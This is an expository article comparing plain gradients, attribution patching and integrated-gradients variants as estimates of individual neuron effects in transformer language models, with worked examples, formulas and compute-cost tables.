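# Integrated gradients and plain gradients as estimates of neuron importance in large language models

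## What is a neuron's effect, and why is it estimated instead of measured?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Given "The capital of Japan is", a competent model assigns most of the probability to "Tokyo". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how the network's internal calculations produce such an output. They often start with localization, which means finding the parts of the model that matter for a given behaviour. The smallest part they commonly single out is the neuron. Even a modest model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, and measuring the effect of each one takes at least one extra run of the model. Researchers therefore estimate these effects, often from gradients, the derivatives also used in training. The two widely used estimators,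 the plain gradient and integrated gradients, can disagree about the same neuron, partly because "effect" can mean two different quantities.

### Neurons and activations

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer converts each token into a vector (a list of several thousand numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward block (also called an MLP), which processes each position separately. Both blocks add their results to a running vector at each position, called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns this vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

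In its older form the feed-forward block computes

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \phi(xW_{\text{in}})\,W_{\text{out}}$$

where $x$ is the incoming vector. The first matrix expands $x$ into a longer hidden vector, and $\phi$ applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate (ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero). The second matrix, the down-projection, brings the result back to the original length. A neuron is one coordinate of the hidden vector after the nonlinearity, and its activation $a_i$ is the number it outputs at one token position for one prompt. Since the last step is a matrix multiplication, the block's output is a sum, $\sum_i a_i v_i$, in which $v_i$ is a fixed vector belonging to neuron $i$. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) likens the arrangement to a memory: the first matrix holds patterns to match, the second holds the associated content,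 and the activation sets how much of that content enters the sum.

Most recent models use a gated version, which Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, proposed together with several relatives:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \big(\mathrm{Swish}(xW_{\text{gate}}) \odot xW_{\text{up}}\big)\,W_{\text{down}}, \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 all have this design. Gating matters for attribution because it lets activations be strongly positive or strongly negative, as *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) explains. If the gate input is 2 and the other input is −3, the activation is about 1.76 × −3, or −5.3, and the neuron subtracts its vector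 from the residual stream. Raising that activation slightly moves it toward zero and weakens the neuron's contribution, so the sign of a slope is hard to interpret without the sign of the activation.

Papers take a neuron's value from different points in a gated block. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) uses the value after Swish but before the multiplication. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use the product, just before the down-projection. The product is the natural choice for attribution because it is the coefficient on $v_i$ and the gate affects the output only through it. Here, "neuron" means this product. Arora and colleagues also prefer these coordinates to those of the block's output because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate of the hidden vector separately, which encourages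 features to align with individual neurons, while nothing comparable favors the output's coordinates. They count the same neuron at two token positions as two separate units.

### Choosing an output metric

An effect has to be an effect on some number, and researchers call that number the output metric. The model's raw scores are logits, one per token, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities:

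$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

The obvious metric is the probability of the correct token, which *Neuron Empirical Gradient* (Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga, 2024) uses. Others prefer its logarithm, or the difference between two logits, such as the logit for "Tokyo" minus the logit for "Kyoto". In their grammar experiments, Arora and colleagues subtract the logit of the wrong verb form from that of the right one.

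The choice of output metric can change which components seem important. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. Log probability stops rising meaningfully once the correct token is the model's top guess. The logit difference between two candidate tokens avoids both problems and cancels out the effect of components that raise both equally, such as a neuron that favours Japanese cities in general. Heimersheim and Nanda trust it most, but they warn that when the model starts out favouring the wrong answer, an intervention that merely damages the model reduces its preference for that answer and so looks like an improvement.

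Probability also cannot fall below zero, which limits how large a negative effect it can show. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested GPT-2 small on sentences that the model must complete with the right one of two names. In the altered run, where they intervened, the right name had an average probability of 0.03, so no component could lower that average by more than 0.03. One attention head already known to hurt the correct answer was missed when they measured probability but showed up clearly when they measured logit difference.

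On a single prompt, the slopes of probability and log probability rank neurons in the same order, because the derivative of $p$ is $p$ times the derivative of $\log p$, and $p$ is the same for every neuron. The rankings can differ after averaging over prompts, because probability gives relatively more weight to prompts where the model assigns the right answer a high probability.

### Local slope and removal effect

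Write $F(a_i \leftarrow v)$ for the value of the output metric when a researcher runs the model on a prompt, forces neuron $i$ to the value $v$ at one position, and lets everything downstream recompute. The local slope is the derivative of this function at the activation the neuron actually has:

$$S_i = \left.\frac{dF(a_i \leftarrow v)}{dv}\right|_{v=a_i}$$

The removal effect compares the model as it stands with a model in which some reference value $b$ replaces the activation:

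$$R_i(b) = F(a_i \leftarrow b) - F(a_i \leftarrow a_i)$$

The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) defines the causal effect of any internal component as the same difference. Under this sign convention, a neuron that supports the answer has a negative removal effect. Some authors rank neurons by the absolute size of the effect.

Suppose the metric is the probability a model gives "Tokyo" after "The capital of Japan is", and that probability is 0.80. A neuron has an activation of 3.0 at the last token. The slope describes how the probability would change if the activation rose slightly, say from 3.00 to 3.01. The removal effect is how much the probability would change if the neuron contributed nothing, or only its average amount. Either can be large while the other is small. If the probability hardly changes between activations of 2 and 4 but falls to 0.55 at zero,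 the slope is close to zero and the removal effect is −0.25. Another neuron might have an activation of 0.05 and a slope of 0.10. The probability is sensitive to changes in this activation, but setting it to zero lowers the probability by only about half a percentage point.

The slope and the removal effect can rank neurons differently even when the output changes linearly with each neuron's activation. In that case $R_i(0) = -a_i S_i$, so the removal effect also depends on the size of the activation. Neither is a truer measure of a neuron's importance. The slope is useful for adjusting the output by small changes, while the removal effect shows whether the present answer depends on the neuron.

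### Measuring the two directly

To measure a slope, one can move the activation and record the output. Zhao and colleagues do this on factual questions, one of which asks the model for the missing first word of a sentence ending "is the capital of Japan". They shift one neuron's activation by amounts from −10 to +10 in steps of 0.2, a range wide enough to cover most activations in the models they studied, and record the probability of "Tokyo" each time. That takes 100 runs. They then fit a straight line through the origin. If $\delta_k$ is the $k$-th shift and $\Delta_k$ the resulting change in probability, the least-squares slope is

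$$g_i = \frac{\sum_k \delta_k \Delta_k}{\sum_k \delta_k^2}$$

They call this the neuron empirical gradient. It matches the local slope only to the extent that the response is close to linear over the whole window. They narrowed the window to ±2 when they used this gradient as the standard for judging estimators.

Arora and colleagues scale activations instead of shifting them. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and multiplied a single neuron's activation by factors between 0 and 2. On most of the questions, this could switch the model's top answer from the capital (Austin) to the state (Texas). They chose the neuron for its high attribution score, so the result can't be generalized to typical neurons, but it shows that one neuron among hundreds of thousands can change an answer.

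Measuring a removal effect takes only one altered run per neuron, but choosing the replacement value is difficult. Zero ablation simply sets the activation to zero, which deletes the neuron's term from the sum. Heimersheim and Nanda object that zero has no special meaning for an activation, and if a neuron's usual value is far from zero, zeroing it gives the later layers an input unlike any in training. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a dataset, which removes only the part specific to the prompt.

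Activation patching replaces the neuron's activation with its value from a contrasting prompt. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction for non-experts, illustrates it with "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". To test a neuron on "The capital of Japan is", a researcher could run "The capital of France is" and store the neuron's activation at the last token, run the Japan prompt normally, and then run the Japan prompt again with the stored activation in place. If the logit of "Tokyo" falls relative to that of "Paris", the neuron carries something that differs between the two countries. A neuron that responds to any request for a capital city has roughly the same activation in both prompts, so it gets a patching score near zero, even though zero ablation might ruin the answer. With "The currency of Japan is" as the contrast, that neuron could score near the top and a neuron specific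 to Japan near the bottom.

The effect of removing a neuron also depends heavily on what replaces its activation, so it is only well defined when the replacement is stated. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama replaced the activations of a random half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B, which normally predicts the next token correctly 60% of the time. Accuracy fell to 50% with mean ablation, to 48% with zero ablation, and to between 18% and 27% with activations from random inputs. This experiment replaced many attention neurons at once, and random inputs are a far harsher source of replacements than a well-matched prompt. Zhang and Nanda recommend matched prompts because they keep activations within the range the model normally produces.

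Removal can also understate a neuron's importance, whatever replacement is used. Suppose either of two neurons is enough to produce "Tokyo". Replacing one changes nothing because the other is still there, so both get a removal effect of zero. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest patching in the opposite direction, which here means inserting the Japanese activation into the French run and checking whether the output moves towards "Tokyo". That finds both neurons, but it misses neurons that work only in combination, which ordinary removal does find. Other components can also compensate for a removed one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite earlier work in which backup components made up about 70% of what the removed component had contributed, so the measured effect was less than a third of the original contribution.

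### What measurement costs

Llama2-7B, a small model by current standards, has 32 layers with 11,008 neurons each, or 352,256 neurons. Zero ablation of every neuron on one prompt, at one token position, takes 352,256 runs plus one unaltered run for comparison. Measuring every neuron's slope with 100 shifts takes 35,225,600 runs. If a run took a twentieth of a second, the first job would take almost five hours and the second about twenty days, and each would cover only the fact that Tokyo is the capital of Japan. An efficient program can store the outputs of the layers below the neuron and recompute only the layers above it. This saves roughly half the work on average, so the jobs would still take about two and a half hours and ten days.

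Direct measurement takes more runs as researchers seek more detailed or more general results. Measuring each neuron separately at every position of a five-token prompt takes five times as many runs. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron-position combinations for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, and each combination needs its own run. Researchers also average over many prompts to avoid conclusions that hold for only one. Arora and colleagues use 300 pairs of sentences per grammar task on Llama 3.1 8B, which has 458,752 neurons, so ablating each neuron at just one position would take about 138 million runs per task. Finding neurons that matter only jointly would take further runs, and Llama2-7B has some 62 billion pairs of neurons. Researchers therefore use direct measurement mainly on samples. To compare estimators,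 Zhao and colleagues measured 100 neurons per prompt, which is less than 0.03% of the neurons in Llama2-7B.

Gradients offer a way around this because backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, computes the derivative of one output number with respect to every activation in a single backward pass. The plain gradient is that derivative at the neuron's current activation. Integrated gradients multiplies the difference between the current activation and a baseline value by the average derivative along the path between them. On Llama2-7B, Zhao and colleagues report average running times of 0.149 seconds for the plain gradient and 19.349 seconds for integrated gradients. Kramár and colleagues use a gradient-based estimate as a first filter, then measure the highest-scoring components directly. The direct measurement removes components whose estimates were too high, but it cannot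 by itself recover an important neuron whose estimate was near the bottom.

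## What does a plain gradient say about a neuron?

The plain gradient of a neuron is, by definition, its local slope $S_i$. Researchers also use it to predict the effect of removing the neuron, by multiplying it by the change in activation that removal would cause. This prediction is right only if the output changes linearly over that range.

### One backward pass

Backpropagation applies the chain rule from the output towards the input. Suppose the metric is the log probability of "Tokyo". The program first runs the model on the prompt and stores the intermediate values. At the top of the model, the logit of each token $w$ is the dot product of the final vector $h$ with a vector $u_w$ belonging to that token. The derivative of the metric with respect to $h$ therefore has a closed form, which *DataDignity* (2026) spells out:

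$$\frac{\partial \log p_{\text{Tokyo}}}{\partial h} = u_{\text{Tokyo}} - \sum_w p_w u_w$$

This is the vector for "Tokyo" minus the average vector over the vocabulary, weighted by the model's own probabilities.

The program then carries this derivative down through the layers, multiplying at each step by the derivative of the operation that the forward pass performed there. At the point where a feed-forward block adds its output to the residual stream, the result is a vector $g$, which holds the sensitivity of the metric to each coordinate of the stream. The block's output is $\sum_i a_i v_i$, so a tiny increase in $a_i$ moves the stream by that amount along $v_i$, and

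$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i} = g \cdot v_i$$

All neurons in a layer share the same $g$ at a given position, so multiplying $g$ by the down-projection matrix once gives the gradients of all 11,008 neurons in a layer of Llama2-7B. The program then continues through the block and the attention block below it to get a new $g$ for the next layer down.

Nanda estimates in *Attribution Patching* that a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, regardless of the number of neurons. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, so on a 100-token prompt, one forward and one backward pass replace 30.7 million separate interventions, using about as much compute as three forward passes.

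The gradient includes every route from the neuron to the output, since $g$ accounts for how later layers respond. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) instead stops the gradient at all other feed-forward blocks, so its scores cover only influence through attention and the residual stream. These scores are not slopes of $F$, but the study's main finding held when the researchers let the gradient through those blocks.

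Apart from rounding, the gradient is exact, but only for an infinitesimal change added to the activation. A neuron can have a large gradient without being active. In an older model with ReLU, for example, a neuron that outputs zero can still have a large $g \cdot v_i$, which describes what would happen if the neuron began to fire.

### From slope to removal

The step from slope to removal is a Taylor expansion. For some value $\xi$ between the current activation and the new value $v$,

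$$F(a_i \leftarrow v) = F(a_i \leftarrow a_i) + S_i\,(v - a_i) + \tfrac{1}{2}F''(\xi)\,(v-a_i)^2$$

Dropping the last term and setting $v = 0$ gives an estimate of zero ablation:

$$R_i(0) \approx -a_i S_i$$

The product $a_i S_i$, gradient times activation, estimates how far the metric would fall if the neuron's activation were set to zero. In *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025) derive it as an estimate of the drop in an answer's probability. In *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) use it to rank neurons in seven open models because integrated gradients would need several passes per example. Both groups check their rankings by suppressing the top neurons.

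The estimate depends on where in the block researchers read the neuron's value, even when the measured effect does not. Kramár and colleagues read it after the nonlinearity because the metric is closer to a linear function of the value there. Yamamoto and colleagues use the output of the gate projection. Suppose the gate input is −2 and the other input is 3. The neuron's activation is about −0.72, and setting either the gate input or the activation to zero raises the activation by 0.72. But Swish slopes slightly downwards at −2, so a linear estimate made at the gate gives a fall of 0.54. The estimated effect has the wrong sign even if everything after the neuron is linear.

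The same expansion works for a replacement taken from another prompt. If $a_i'$ is the neuron's activation on the contrasting prompt, then

$$R_i(a_i') \approx (a_i' - a_i)\,S_i$$

Nanda introduced this estimate in 2023 as attribution patching. It takes two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass. If a neuron's activation is 3.0 on the Japan prompt and 2.5 on the France prompt, and the slope is 0.02, the estimated effect of patching is −0.01, while the estimated effect of zero ablation is −0.06. Nanda inserts activations from the prompt with the right answer into the contrasting run and takes the gradient in that contrasting run. Kramár and colleagues do the reverse, as in the formula above. The two directions use slopes from different runs, so they can give different scores for the same pair of prompts.

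With these estimates, a layer's score is the sum of its neurons' scores, which Nanda considers a practical advantage. The neurons' measured effects do not always add up to the layer's measured effect, for instance when two neurons can compensate for each other.

### The size of the error

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyse what the linear estimate leaves out. For one neuron and a shift $\delta = b - a_i$ towards the replacement value $b$, the error is

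$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}F''(a_i)\,\delta^2 + \text{a remainder of order } \delta^3$$

The exact effect is $\delta$ times the metric's average slope between $a_i$ and $b$, but the estimate uses the slope at $a_i$ instead. The error is therefore zero when the metric is linear in the activation over that whole range. Otherwise, it is zero only if steeper and flatter stretches happen to average out to the slope at $a_i$.

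In the Tokyo example, suppose the slope is 0.02 at an activation of 3.0 and increases by 0.02 for each unit the activation falls. Zero ablation then lowers the probability by 0.15, but the gradient estimate is a fall of only 0.06. Reducing the activation to 2.5 lowers the probability by 0.0125, and the estimate is 0.01. The error is 150% of the estimate for zero ablation and 25% for the smaller shift, which is a sixth of the size. Zhang and Wang use this ratio, computed from the second-order term alone, as a reliability score because it needs no intervention. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but almost two thirds of the components it flagged were false alarms.

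The size of the error depends on the component and the task. Across fourteen combinations of model and task, Zhang and Wang found that the average error for the five most influential components was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found only a weak relationship between estimated and measured effects for connections inside a small model (R² = 0.27). The estimates were about twice as large as the measured effects overall, and in the outliers the researchers examined, the curve flattened on the way to the replacement value. A few components can account for most of the error. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that four components accounted for 80% of it in GPT-2.

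Neurons are probably an easier case than these figures suggest. Nanda found the estimate good for the outputs of single attention heads and bad for the whole residual stream. Transformers rescale the stream before each block, so the effect of a change depends on its size relative to the rest of the stream, and one neuron usually supplies a small part. Zhang and Wang also tested a correction that adds the second-order term. It removed 56–67% of the error for neurons read before the nonlinearity but only 2–7% for neurons read after it. They attribute the smaller gain to the nearly linear response of neurons read after the nonlinearity. The gain would also be small if the remaining error were mostly of higher order, so this result alone does not prove that the estimates are accurate.

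The response can be flat at the current activation and steep further away, which is called saturation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that the linear estimate then gives a small score, however much the activation matters.

### Three scores under one name

Sources use "gradient" for three different scores. Zhao and colleagues' "computational gradient" is the signed derivative. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attributing outputs to input tokens, uses the absolute value, which it calls saliency, and lists the product of input and gradient as a separate method. The survey by Zhang and colleagues gives both the product and the norm of the gradient, which for a single neuron is the absolute value.

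The signed and absolute gradients are in units of the metric per unit of activation. Gradient times activation is in units of the metric itself. Two invented neurons, with probability as the metric, show how much this matters:

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | −5.0 | 0.2 |
| Signed gradient | −0.02 | 0.10 |
| Absolute gradient | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Gradient times activation | 0.10 | 0.02 |

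The signed gradient and its absolute value both rank B first, while gradient times activation ranks A first. A's gradient is negative because raising its activation slightly would lower the probability. But A's activation is −5.0, so removing A means raising its activation by five units to zero, which lowers the probability by an estimated 10 percentage points. The answer depends more on A than on B, although a small fixed change to B's activation would affect the probability more than the same change to A's. The two gradient scores would also disagree if B's gradient were −0.10, since A would then rank first by signed value and B by absolute value.

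Another reason not to read the gradient as a measure of a neuron's contribution is that it depends partly on a scale that has no effect on the model's behaviour. In a gated block, doubling the weights that produce A's ungated input and halving its output vector $v_i$ would leave the model's function unchanged, but A's activation would become −10 and its gradient −0.01. Gradient times activation would still be 0.10.

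How researchers combine scores also determines which neurons they find. Onami and colleagues average the signed product over examples and keep the highest values, which leaves out neurons that work against the answer. A neuron that helps on half the examples and hurts on the other half averages near zero. Kramár and colleagues take absolute values before averaging, so they keep such a neuron but lose the direction of its effect. Yamamoto and colleagues take the maximum over token positions. If a neuron scores 0.05 at one position and −0.06 at another, its maximum is 0.05, but the linear estimate for silencing it at both positions is the sum, −0.01.

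### How the metric rescales the gradient

A neuron reaches the probability of a token only through the logits. Differentiating the softmax gives $p_t(1-p_t)$ for the token's own logit and $-p_t p_s$ for the logit of any other token $s$, as *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples* (2024) sets out. For a neuron that moves many logits at once, this becomes

$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial a_i} = p_t\left(\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial a_i} - \sum_s p_s \frac{\partial z_s}{\partial a_i}\right)$$

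The expression in brackets is the gradient of the log probability. In the simplest case, a neuron raises only the logit of the correct token, by one unit per unit of activation. Its gradient then depends on the metric and on how confident the model already is:

| Probability of the token | Gradient of probability | Gradient of log probability | Gradient of logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.99 | 1 |
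| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 1 |

Within a single prompt these factors are the same for every neuron, so they affect the ranking only when researchers average over prompts. With log probability, a prompt on which the model is 99% sure counts for a fiftieth as much as one on which it is 50% sure. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) addresses the same problem in tracing predictions to training examples, and argues for the log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, whose gradient does not shrink as the model becomes confident.

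Switching to the raw logit can change the ranking even on a single prompt. A neuron that raises every logit equally has a positive logit gradient but doesn't change any probability. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, compared the metrics on 120 questions, using integrated gradients on prompt tokens. The rank correlation was 0.57 between logit and log probability, and 0.47 between log probability and probability. With plain gradients, log probability and probability give the same ranking for a single target token, because the two gradients differ only by the factor $p_t$. Integrated gradients can give different rankings because $p_t$ changes along the path.

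The metric also affects how well the linear estimate predicts the effect of removing a neuron. Suppose the model gives "Tokyo" a probability of 0.80, and a neuron adds 3 to the "Tokyo" logit, in proportion to its activation, without affecting any other logit. Zero ablation lowers the probability to 0.17, a fall of 0.63, while gradient times activation predicts a fall of 0.48. For log probability, the true fall is 1.57 and the predicted fall is 0.60. For the logit, both are 3. Nanda uses the difference between two logits partly because it is close to linear in the final residual stream. Kramár and colleagues agree that this metric might favour the estimate, but they mostly use log probability because a logit difference depends on the choice of the second token and several continuations may be plausible.

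The plain gradient is useless when the metric is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a popular measure of how far the altered model's whole output distribution has moved from the original. The divergence is never negative and is zero when nothing has changed, so it is at its minimum for the unaltered model. Syed and colleagues point out that every gradient is zero at that minimum, so attribution patching gives every neuron a score of zero, including neurons whose removal would change the answer.

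## How is integrated gradients applied to a neuron inside the model?

Integrated gradients (IG) replaces the slope at a single activation with the average slope along a path from a baseline to that activation. The method was designed for a network's inputs, so researchers who applied it to neurons had to choose whether to vary one neuron, a whole layer or the prompt along the path. That choice determines whether the score equals the effect of removing the neuron.

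### The original method

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) wanted to divide a network's output among its inputs, such as the pixels of an image or the numbers in a token's vector. They objected to plain gradients because these miss an input's effect once the output has saturated, meaning it no longer changes with that input. In their example, a network with one input computes $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit, even though raising it from 0 to 2 changes the output from 0 to 1.

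They compare the input $x$ with a baseline $x'$ that represents missing information, such as a black image or a vector of zeros. All inputs move from the baseline to their actual values in a straight line, and each input's score is the distance it moves times its average gradient on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j(x) = (x_j - x_j')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha$$

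In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the full change in the output.

With several inputs, the scores add up to the whole change:

$$\sum_j \mathrm{IG}_j(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

Sundararajan and colleagues call this the completeness axiom. It holds because the inputs' gradients, each multiplied by the distance that input moves, add up to the rate at which $F$ changes along the path. Integrating that rate gives the total change. The same argument works for a curved path $\gamma$ between the same two points, if each input's score is

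$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial \gamma_j}\,\frac{d\gamma_j}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

Completeness fixes the total credit but not how it is divided among the inputs. At each point on the path, the credit an input receives depends on how sensitive the output is to that input and how fast the input is changing.

### Moving one neuron

The simplest way to apply IG inside a model is to treat one neuron as the only input. The prompt stays fixed, neuron $i$ moves from a baseline value $b$ to its actual activation $a_i$, and everything downstream recomputes. Writing $G(v)$ for $F(a_i \leftarrow v)$,

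$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (a_i - b)\int_0^1 G'\big(b + \alpha(a_i - b)\big)\,d\alpha = \int_b^{a_i} G'(v)\,dv = G(a_i) - G(b) = -R_i(b)$$

The second step substitutes $v = b + \alpha(a_i - b)$, and the third applies the fundamental theorem of calculus. The result still holds with kinks such as those in ReLU, because $G$ is continuous and has a derivative everywhere except at isolated points. Sundararajan and colleagues likewise observe that if only one input differs from the baseline, completeness attributes the entire change in output to that input.

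Exact IG for a single neuron is therefore the removal effect with its sign reversed. If the baseline is zero, it equals the fall in the metric under zero ablation. If the baseline is the neuron's value on a contrasting prompt, it equals the fall under activation patching. In the earlier Tokyo example, the slope rises steadily from 0.02 at the actual activation to 0.08 at zero, so it averages 0.05. Multiplying this average by 3, the distance from the actual activation to zero, gives 0.15, the true fall in probability.

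Because of the same identity, there is no point in computing IG separately for each neuron. Each point on the path takes a forward and a backward pass, so 20 points for every neuron in Llama2-7B would take about seven million pairs of passes. Zero ablation gives the same values with 352,256 altered forward runs and no approximation error. IG takes less computation than ablation only when many neurons share a path, and in that case the identity no longer holds.

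### Moving a layer

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, used IG to look for neurons that express particular facts in BERT, a model that fills in masked words. They score a neuron by

$$\mathrm{Attr}_i = a_i\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(a_i \leftarrow \alpha a_i)}{\partial a_i}\,d\alpha$$

where $P$ is the probability of the correct word, and they report that silencing the top-scoring neurons lowers this probability. Only one neuron moves in the formula, so it equals the zero-ablation effect exactly.

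"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" reports a running time too short for its formula, which gives each neuron its own path. The BERT model it uses has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, so with 20 steps per path and nine prompts per fact, separate paths would take 6.6 million forward and backward passes per fact. The reported time is 13.3 seconds per fact, which would require half a million passes a second, far more than the V100 GPUs used could manage. Scaling all the neurons in a layer together takes only 2,160 passes, or about 160 a second. The open-source replication *knowledge neurons*, which extends the method to GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, reports a running time of about a day for the whole dataset of some 250,000 prompts, which is also too short for separate paths. The published scores almost certainly come from paths on which many neurons change at once, most plausibly a layer at a time,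 so they don't measure the effect of setting a single neuron to zero (zero ablation).

IG-activations, a version that Arora and colleagues credit to Marks and colleagues (2025), has a similar gap between its formula and its computation. The neuron starts at its value on a contrasting prompt, or at zero when there is no such prompt. The formula again changes one neuron at a time, but Arora and colleagues report using 10 backward passes, which is too few to follow a separate path for each of the 458,752 neurons.

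When a whole layer moves, with $\mathbf{a}$ for its vector of activations at one position and $\mathbf{b}$ for the baseline vector, a neuron's score is

$$(a_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(\mathbf{a} \leftarrow \mathbf{b} + \alpha(\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b})\big)}{\partial a_i}\,d\alpha$$

The slope in the integral now depends on the values of the other neurons, which are also moving from the baseline. Completeness holds for the layer as a whole, meaning that the neurons' scores add up to the drop in the metric when $\mathbf{b}$ replaces the entire vector, and each score is that neuron's share of the drop.

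### Moving the prompt

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, kept the original path through the inputs and asked how much of the attribution flows through a given neuron. They call the answer conductance. The chain rule splits each input's gradient into the parts that pass through different neurons, and summing neuron $i$'s part over all inputs gives

$$\mathrm{Cond}_i = \sum_j (x_j - x_j')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}\,\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha$$

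This is expensive, because it needs the derivative of every neuron with respect to every input. The computation scaled so badly that Dhamdhere and colleagues limited one of their experiments to 100 images. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, found a shortcut. Since $x_j - x_j'$ is the speed at which input $j$ moves, the sum over inputs is simply the speed at which the neuron's activation changes:

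$$\mathrm{Cond}_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}\,\frac{da_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha \approx \sum_{k=1}^m \left.\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}\right|_{k/m}\Big(a_i(\tfrac{k}{m}) - a_i(\tfrac{k-1}{m})\Big)$$

A program can run the model at $m$ points between the baseline input and the real one, record every neuron's activation and gradient at each point, and multiply each gradient by the change in that neuron's activation since the previous point. The same passes cover every neuron in every layer. Shrikumar and colleagues call this Neuron Integrated Gradients, and *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (2026) applies it to models that rank search results. The name can mislead users of the software library Captum, whose function of the same name attributes a neuron's activation to the inputs instead of attributing the output to the neuron.

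IG-inputs follows the same path but averages the gradient first and multiplies by the neuron's total change at the end:

$$\mathrm{IGinp}_i = \big(a_i(1) - a_i(0)\big)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^m \left.\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}\right|_{k/m}$$

Arora and colleagues trace IG-inputs to Hanna and colleagues (2024) and call its path integral "misspecified", because it ignores variation in how fast the activation changes. IG-inputs and conductance agree if the activation changes at a constant rate. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 for the first half of the path and then rises steadily to 2, while the output rises one for one with the activation up to 1 and then stays flat. Conductance is 1, the true change in the output. The gradient is 1 for the first three quarters of the path, including the half where the activation doesn't change, so IG-inputs gives 2 × 0.75, or 1.5.

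Dhamdhere and colleagues show that the conductances in any one layer add up to $F(x) - F(x')$ if everything that affects the output passes through that layer. In a transformer, the residual stream carries information around each feed-forward block, so the conductances of a block's neurons add up only to the part of the change in output that goes through that block.

*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) analyses a path on which every component in the model moves together. A number $t$ sets how far each component has moved from its value on a contrasting prompt towards the value it computes from its own inputs. Those inputs also change with $t$, so a neuron's activation generally does not move in a straight line as $t$ increases steadily.

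For Llama2-7B, with 20 steps and one token position, the main versions compare as follows:

| Version | What moves | What the score is | Forward–backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-neuron IG | One neuron | Removal effect, sign reversed | 7,045,120 |
| Layer IG | All neurons in a layer | Share of the effect of replacing the layer | 640 |
| Conductance | The input, and with it every neuron | Gradient times change in activation, summed along the path | 20 |
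| IG-inputs | The input, and with it every neuron | Average gradient times total change in activation | 20 |

### How a shared path divides credit

A pair of invented neurons shows what a shared path does to the scores. Both have an activation of 1 and a baseline of 0. In one model, either neuron is enough for the answer, and the metric is $0.7 \times \min(1, a_1 + a_2)$. In another, both are necessary, and the metric is $0.7 \times a_1 a_2$. The scores for either neuron are:

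| | Either is enough | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Fall when one neuron is set to zero | 0 | 0.70 |
| Gradient times activation | 0 | 0.70 |
| IG with one neuron moving | 0 | 0.70 |
| IG with both moving | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Setting both neurons to zero lowers the metric by 0.70 in both models, and IG on the shared path splits this drop equally between them. This gives credit to redundant neurons that removing one neuron at a time would miss. But a redundant neuron gets the same score as a necessary one, so a high score on a shared path doesn't mean that removing that neuron alone would change the answer.

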